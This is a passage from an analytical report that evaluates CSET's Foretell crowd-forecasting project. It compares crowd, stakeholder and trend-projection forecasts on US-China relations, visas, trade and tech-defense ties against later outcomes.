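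The crowd also had newer information, because the stakeholders answered once, before mid-August, while the crowd could keep updating until November. In the meantime, new figures showed that fundraising by private technology companies had jumped 25 percent in a quarter. The crowd forecast $239 billion for that metric, against the stakeholders' $183 billion, and Page acknowledges that the new data probably influenced the crowd's forecast. The crowd's judgment was also not fully independent, since Page and Aiken had published the stakeholders' average forecasts on the day the crowd phase began.

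The brief contains no evidence that any stakeholder changed their mind. Page hoped the exercise would focus the debate, lead people with outlying forecasts to reconsider, and leave a record that would make surprises easier to notice. It did produce the record. To find out whether the crowd could settle the disagreement, CSET would have had to show the crowd's forecasts to the 17 stakeholders and then ask them again where relations were heading.

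### Conditional forecasts

Page called the study a proof of concept. He acknowledged that it left out some factors because they are hard to measure, even though the stakeholders considered them critical. These included AI regulation, the Defense Department's culture, and the obstacles facing companies new to defense contracting. He recommended combining crowd forecasts with qualitative methods such as scenario planning.

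He also proposed adding conditional forecasts of a policy's effects, using paired questions like Foretell's earlier ones about visas under Trump and Biden. Suppose forecasters expect big tech defense contracts to reach $2 billion if the Pentagon simplifies its purchasing rules and $1.5 billion if it doesn't. The implied effect of simplifying the rules is $500 million. Asking forecasters about an effect directly would extend the method to factor disagreements.

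Conditional forecasts are harder to check, however. The Pentagon will either simplify its rules or not, so one of the two forecasts can never be scored. The gap between them may also reflect more than the policy's effect, because a Pentagon that simplifies its rules may already be planning to buy more software, in which case contracts would have grown anyway.

### What happened to the forecasts

Seven of the 19 metrics have outcomes that can be compared with the 2021 forecasts. Where the table has two stakeholder figures, the first is the optimists'.

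| Metric | Stakeholders | Crowd | Outcome | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% / 31% | 31% | 38% | Crowd and skeptics |
| Japanese scrambles against Chinese aircraft, fiscal 2023 | 595 | 599 | 479 | Nearly tied |
| Defense Innovation Unit transitions, 2023 | 15.0 / 14.7 | 19.6 | 10 | Skeptics |
| China fires on a vessel in the South China Sea, six months | 24% | 15% | No | Crowd |
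| China seizes a Taiwanese-held feature there, six months | 13% / 21% | 8% | No | Crowd |
| China attacks Vietnam, India or Taiwan, six months | 9% | 9% | No | Tied |
| US acknowledges a lethal strike by an autonomous drone, one year | 7% / 16% | 17% | No | Optimists |

Everyone's forecasts were far off for all three metrics that track a quantity. The confidence figure is the share of Americans who told Gallup they had "some" or "very little" confidence in the military. It was 31 percent in 2021, so the crowd was in effect predicting no change. According to Gallup's *Military and National Defense*, it rose to 40 percent in 2023, then fell to 38 percent in 2024. The crowd was right to side with the skeptics against the optimists, who expected confidence to recover, but it did not predict the large decline in confidence.

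The crowd and the stakeholders both overestimated Japan's scrambles against Chinese aircraft by about a quarter. Japan's Ministry of Defense counted 722 in the fiscal year that began in April 2021 and 479 two years later (*Annual Report on JASDF fighters scramble*, 2026). Updating made the crowd's forecast worse. The crowd had raised its forecast for fiscal 2023 to 705 by the time the question closed in April 2022, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archived question page, *How will the number of Japanese Air Force responses to threats* (2021).

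The crowd did worse than both groups on the Defense Innovation Unit. The unit had 17 transitions in fiscal 2022, according to Breaking Defense, but only 10 the next year, according to its *FY 2023 Annual Report*. The unit argued that fewer transitions did not necessarily mean less impact. Defense News (2024) reported that one of the 10, for a small underwater drone, led to a contract worth up to $350 million, the largest in the unit's history. But the drone's maker, Huntington Ingalls, builds warships for the Navy, and the study defined Silicon Valley as technology companies whose business models do not depend on defense contracts. Even a correct forecast of transitions would therefore have been a weak guide to relations with Silicon Valley.

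None of the four yes-or-no events happened, so the lowest forecasts scored best. On the seizure of a Taiwanese-held feature, the crowd's Brier score was 0.01, against 0.05 for the stakeholders' average forecast of 16 percent. Someone who answered zero every time would have beaten both, and four non-events are too few to show whether the crowd's 8 percent was a better estimate than the stakeholders' 16. The crowd's forecast of a shooting had fallen to 2 percent when the question closed in September 2022, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Chinese military or other maritime security forces fire upon another* (2021). Its forecast on the autonomous drone moved in the wrong direction, and a later version of the study's web page listed the chance as 24 percent.

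The 2021 revenue forecasts were probably all too high, especially the optimists'. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook* (2021) shows that by August 2022 the crowd had cut its forecast for the year to mid-2024 from $2.3 trillion to $1.94 trillion. It put revenue for the year to mid-2022 at $1.58 trillion. Reaching $2.3 trillion from there would have taken growth of about 21 percent a year, but Amazon (2024), the largest of the five companies by sales, reported 10 percent growth for the second quarter of 2024.

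The two groups differed most over defense contracts, but that dispute was never resolved. The organizers voided the question after losing access to Bloomberg Government's contract data, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual dollar amount of DoD contracts* (2021). The metric was also narrow, counting only money the Defense Department had formally committed, which came to $878 million in the year to March 2021. A summary from Brown University cites an estimate that US military and intelligence agencies awarded at least $28 billion to Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet between 2018 and 2022, or more than $5 billion a year. The two figures cover different agencies and companies, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the metric missed much of the business.

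The stakeholders' five-year horizon ended in 2026. In response to the 2018 protests, Google had let its contract lapse for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. In May 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the company had a new AI contract with the Pentagon and that its employees now appeared to have limited leverage. One contract can't settle the question for all of Silicon Valley, but the study counted this kind of exchange as improvement, so it supports the optimists' view. The contract also came after confidence in the military had fallen further than either group or the crowd had forecast. Most stakeholders believed such a fall would damage relations. Other factors may have outweighed it, or the stakeholders may have been wrong about its effect. That is a factor disagreement, which a more accurate forecast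 of the Gallup poll would not have resolved.

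## How accurate were Foretell's forecasts?

CSET ran its broadest accuracy test in March 2021, several months before the stakeholder study. It compared the crowd's forecasts with the historical projections on the 16 metrics whose outcomes were known by then. The crowd's average error was 0.28 and the projections' was 0.54, measured in trend departures, which are gaps divided by the size of the projection's 95 percent interval. The crowd was closer on nine metrics and the projection on two. CSET counted the other five as ties because the errors differed by less than 0.1.

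### The 16-metric test

US-China trade in 2020 shows how the scoring worked. The interval for that year's projection was $151 billion.

| | Value | Gap from projection | Trend departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical projection | $635 billion | none | 0 |
| Crowd forecast | $510 billion | $125 billion below | −0.8 |
| Actual trade | $560 billion | $75 billion below | −0.5 |

The actual figure was −0.5, so the projection was off by 0.5 and the crowd's forecast of −0.8 was off by 0.3. Forecasters correctly predicted that trade would fall short of its trend, but they overestimated the shortfall by $50 billion.

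A forecast of no change from 2019 would have been more accurate than both. It would have been almost exactly right, because trade that year was also about $560 billion. CSET did not include such a forecast in its test.

The full results were as follows. The size of the actual departure, ignoring its sign, is also the projection's error.

| Metric | Actual departure | Crowd's forecast | Crowd's error | Closer |
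|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software jobs open to remote workers | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 | Crowd |
| O-1 visas for Chinese nationals | −1.5 | −0.7 | 0.8 | Crowd |
| News articles on privacy and security | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Crowd |
| Ratio of AI publications to job postings | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 | Crowd |
| Unfavorable US views of China | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Crowd |
| US-China trade | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | Crowd |
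| Negative framing of facial recognition | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Tie |
| Funding for facial recognition companies | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | Tie |
| AI publications | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 | Crowd |
| Defense Department AI contracts | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Crowd |
| Defense Department AI grants | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | Tie |
| Funding for private technology companies | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Projection |
| Jobs requiring machine-learning skills | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Crowd |
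| Big technology companies' revenue | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | Tie |
| Funding for startups | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Tie |
| Computer vision's share of papers | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Projection |

CSET's table lists the projection's error on the ratio of AI publications to job postings as 0.5, almost certainly a misprint for 0.9. The actual departure was −0.9, and the published average of 0.54 is correct only if the error is 0.9.

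A few surprises account for much of the crowd's lead over the projection. Remote jobs, whose historical data are in doubt, account for about a third of it. Excluding remote jobs and O-1 visas, the two largest surprises, narrows the lead but doesn't eliminate it. The crowd's average error is then about 0.24 and the projection's about 0.40, calculated from the rounded figures.

The projection was also easy to beat that year. If its intervals were sound, about one outcome in 20 should have fallen outside them, which is less than one for 16 metrics. If the interval size CSET used is the full width, any outcome more than half that size from the projection was outside, and at least five were. If the metrics were independent, that would happen about one time in a thousand. If the size is instead the distance from the projection to one edge, only two outcomes were clearly outside, which is unremarkable.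 On the first reading, the pandemic had broken the patterns that the projections extended. Forecasters knew that offices had closed and consulates had stopped issuing most visas, but the smoothing formula didn't account for this. The test is good evidence that informed people can correct an extrapolation in an abnormal year, but weak evidence that they can do so in an ordinary one.

Dividing by the interval can also make a large miss look small. The crowd expected $94.6 million in Defense Department AI grants in the third quarter of 2020, more than twice the actual figure of $41.3 million. Because grant spending is so erratic, this counted as an error of only 0.3.

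CSET warned that the sample was small and that the forecasts covered periods of different lengths. Some questions had stayed open during the period being forecast, so forecasters might have seen early data that the projection lacked. CSET recalculated the results where this risk seemed greatest, using earlier forecasts, and found no material difference. It said it would close future questions before the forecast period began.

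CSET found the crowd's mistakes about facial recognition especially informative. Forecasters expected funding for the technology and media controversy about it to stay close to trend, but both declined significantly. CSET took this as a sign of where conventional wisdom was wrong. The two metrics are closely related, however, so both errors may reflect one mistaken belief.

### Trade after the pandemic year

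The result reversed for the next year's trade. In October 2020 the crowd had predicted $505 billion for 2021, against a projection of about $647 billion. Actual trade was $657.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The projection was off by about $10 billion and the crowd by $152 billion. Measured as a trend departure, the crowd's error was about 1.0, larger than any of its errors in the 16-metric test. Predicting no change from 2020 would also have beaten the crowd, with an error of $97 billion.

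Forecasters were slow to raise their estimates of U.S. trade with China. When the question for 2022 opened in March 2021, the crowd's average forecast for 2021 had reached only $524 billion (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *What will total U.S. trade volume with China*, 2021). By November 2021, the crowd gave a 56 percent chance that trade in 2022 would be between $525 billion and $650 billion. It gave a 30 percent chance to the next range up, which proved correct.

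The error in the trade forecast also weakens the October 2020 brief. Replacing that forecast with the actual figure lowers CSET's average for US-China tensions from 0.6 to about 0.4.

### Forecasts that depended on the 2020 election

Shortly before the 2020 election, CSET published three pairs of conditional forecasts.

| Question | If Biden won | If Trump won | Outcome under Biden |
|---|---|---|---|
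| Americans with an unfavorable view of China, 2022 | 68% | 74% | 82% |
| Chinese nationals' share of O visas, fiscal 2021 | 4.5% or 5.5% | 3.5% | Under 2% |
| Chance of a federal antitrust suit against Amazon, Apple or Facebook, January 2021 to January 2025 | 60% | 67% | Suit filed |

CSET gave two figures for the visa share under Biden. Page (2020), in *Forecasting the Election's Effect on “Extraordinary” Chinese Talent in the United States*, put it at 4.5 percent, while CSET's summary of all three forecasts put it at 5.5 percent. The lower figure is probably right, because Page calculated that the difference between the candidates came to more than 300 people at 2019 visa levels, which matches a gap of one percentage point. The 5.5 percent figure may be a mistake, since it was also the actual share in 2019.

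After Biden won, the organizers voided the question versions that were conditional on Trump's re-election without scoring them, according to the page for the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Conditional on President Trump's re-election* (2020). Trump's return to office in 2025 doesn't make them scorable, because they concerned specific earlier dates.

The crowd's estimate of the election's effect therefore can't be tested. Forecasters expected unfavorable opinion to be six points higher under Trump than under Biden, and the 82 percent recorded under Biden neither supports nor refutes that. If their forecasts were 14 points too low for both presidents, the six-point difference would still be correct.

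#### Opinion of China

The Pew Research Center, whose survey settled the question, switched from telephone to online polling, which may explain much of that 14-point miss. Foretell had shown forecasters results from the earlier telephone surveys, which put unfavorable opinion at 66 percent in March 2020 and 73 percent that summer. *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) lists both series, and the online figure for March 2020 was 79 percent, 13 points above the telephone figure.

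If that gap had stayed the same, 82 percent online in 2022 would correspond to about 69 percent by telephone, almost exactly what the crowd predicted. This adjustment is rough, and Pew Research Center's *Spring 2022 Global Attitudes Survey* (2022) urges caution in comparing the two methods.

The change doesn't excuse the crowd's later forecasts. The 2021 survey, also online, put the figure at 77 percent, within the range the crowd had considered most likely, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. residents will have an unfavorable view of China* (2020). Forecasters had that result for months before the 2022 question closed in August 2021, but their final forecast gave only a 14 percent chance of a figure above 80 percent, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

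#### O visas

The crowd correctly expected few O visas to go to Chinese nationals but greatly underestimated the decline. Its final forecast gave a 9 percent chance that their share would be below 2 percent, the actual outcome according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of O visas will go to Chinese nationals* (2020). The U.S. Department of State's *Classes of Nonimmigrants Issued Visas* lists 13,002 O visas that year, so fewer than 260 went to Chinese nationals, down from 1,758 in fiscal 2019.

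CSET had asked about the Chinese share of O visas to separate the effect of US-China tensions from the pandemic's effect on all visas. That method works only if the pandemic reduced travel from every country about equally. In fiscal 2022, total O visas rose to 36,922, more than in 2019, but the Chinese share stayed below 3 percent. The crowd had given that outcome a 32 percent chance, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Worsening relations could explain the low share, but so could China's strict pandemic controls, which lasted through 2022.

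#### The antitrust suit

The crowd did best on the antitrust question. Its forecast had risen to 85 percent when the question closed in December 2021, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. government file an antitrust lawsuit* (2020) lists the suit as filed. The archive does not name the case, but the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023, about four months before the organizers resolved the question.

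### The risk of conflict in the South China Sea

In October 2020 the crowd gave a 17 percent chance that Chinese forces would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea between January 1 and June 30, 2021. *Forecasting Conflict in the South China Sea* (Page and Barker, 2020) compares this with an earlier question about the summer of 2020. Because the earlier question covered a much shorter period, the paper divides each forecast by the number of days it covered. The new forecast was 17 percent over 181 days, or 0.09 percent per day (about one chance in 1,000). In the paper's example from the earlier question, a 10 percent forecast made on August 15 covered 47 days, or about 0.2 percent per day.

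On this measure, the perceived risk rose from June to September and fell sharply in October. Page and Barker offered two explanations. The crowd might have become less worried, and a similar drop in its forecast of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan gave this some support. Or people might not adjust their estimates enough for the length of time a question covers. A constant risk of 0.2 percent per day would add up to about 32 percent over six months, nearly twice what the crowd predicted. Someone who thinks a clash is unlikely, and puts the chance at perhaps 10 or 15 percent whether the question covers six weeks or six months, will appear to see less risk per day over the longer period.

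No shooting occurred. The crowd had lowered its forecast to 11 percent before the period began, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Chinese military or other maritime security forces fire* (2020). The outcome is weak evidence about whether 17 percent was too high, because a half-year without a shooting was 83 percent likely if the true chance was 17 percent and 98 percent likely if it was 2 percent. A steady 17 percent risk would become implausible by the usual 5 percent standard only after 17 such half-years in a row, or more than eight years.

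The crowd gave similar forecasts for later periods. Its final estimate was 14 percent for both the second half of 2021 and September 2021 through February 2022, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Chinese military or other maritime security forces fire* (2021). These periods overlap, so they are not independent tests.

### Scoring the crowd as a whole

The question pages in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive give the outcome and the crowd's final forecast, so they are more useful for judging the crowd's accuracy than the archived season leaderboards. The leaderboards don't show this because they rank individuals relative to the crowd. A season's leader could be far better than the median forecaster while both were badly wrong.

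Applying the ordinary Brier formula to those final forecasts gives the scores below for seven Foretell questions. All seven closed while CSET was running the platform, though other organizations owned it by the time some of the outcomes were known. The last column shows the score for giving every answer the same probability, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

| Question | Probability the crowd gave the outcome | Crowd's score | Equal probabilities |
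|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of China, 2021 | 35% | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Opinion of China, 2022 | 14% | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Chinese share of O visas, fiscal 2021 | 9% | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| Chinese share of O visas, fiscal 2022 | 32% | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| US-China trade, 2022 | 30% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Antitrust suit | 85% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| No shooting in the South China Sea, early 2021 | 89% | 0.02 | 0.50 |

On the five questions about quantities, the crowd's average score was 0.83, slightly worse than if it had given every range the same probability. It did very well on the two yes-or-no questions. Five related questions from an unusual period are not a fair sample of Foretell's work, and this formula gives no credit for favoring a range next to the correct one. Still, these questions covered some of CSET's main measures of US-China tensions, and on three of the five the crowd did no better than equal probabilities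 would have.

Comparison with experts is harder still, since the few known outcomes from the 2021 study favored neither the crowd nor the stakeholders consistently.

### The 2025 scenarios in hindsight

The AI industry was booming by 2025, which rules out Domestic & Securitized, the scenario in which the industry declines. The choice between the other two scenarios depends on relations with China.

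Most of the evidence, including the chip export controls, points to high tensions. Trade recovered in 2021 and 2022 but fell sharply in 2025, when the two governments raised tariffs on each other. They agreed to a trade truce that November, according to Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026). Aiken and Page had proposed a truce as one metric for tracking tensions, though this one followed a severe escalation.

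Public opinion fits less well. In Pew's online surveys, the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of China rose from 79 percent in March 2020 to 83 percent in 2023, then fell to 77 percent in 2025. The share calling China an enemy was 33 percent in 2025, almost the same as in 2021. Tensions were slightly lower in 2025 than when Foretell began, by CSET's opinion metric.

The Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario therefore fits best, because it combines a technology boom with strained relations. The O-visa figures for 2022 are consistent with it, since the United States was admitting more people of extraordinary ability than before the pandemic, but a smaller share of them came from China. A full comparison would need 2025 figures for defense AI spending, skilled migration and remote work. Those figures could contradict the scenario's details, but not the evidence that the AI industry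 was strong and relations with China were poor.

The scenario got some details wrong. It included conflicts in the South China Sea, but events there mostly stayed below armed conflict. From January 2025 to late May 2026, ACLED, which tracks political violence, counted three deliberate collisions, 16 confrontations involving tactics such as water cannons or boarding, and 56 cases of harassment. Foretell's question about shootings excluded ramming and water cannons, so it would have missed many of these incidents.

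The scenario also included worsening relations between the defense and technology sectors, and Aiken and Page proposed antitrust actions as a metric for that trend. The crowd correctly forecast that the government would sue, but Google's new Pentagon contract suggests that relations had improved, so the forecast would have misled analysts about the trend.

CSET had leaned toward Tense Economic-Security Balance in October 2020, though partly because of the crowd's mistaken forecast of weak trade.
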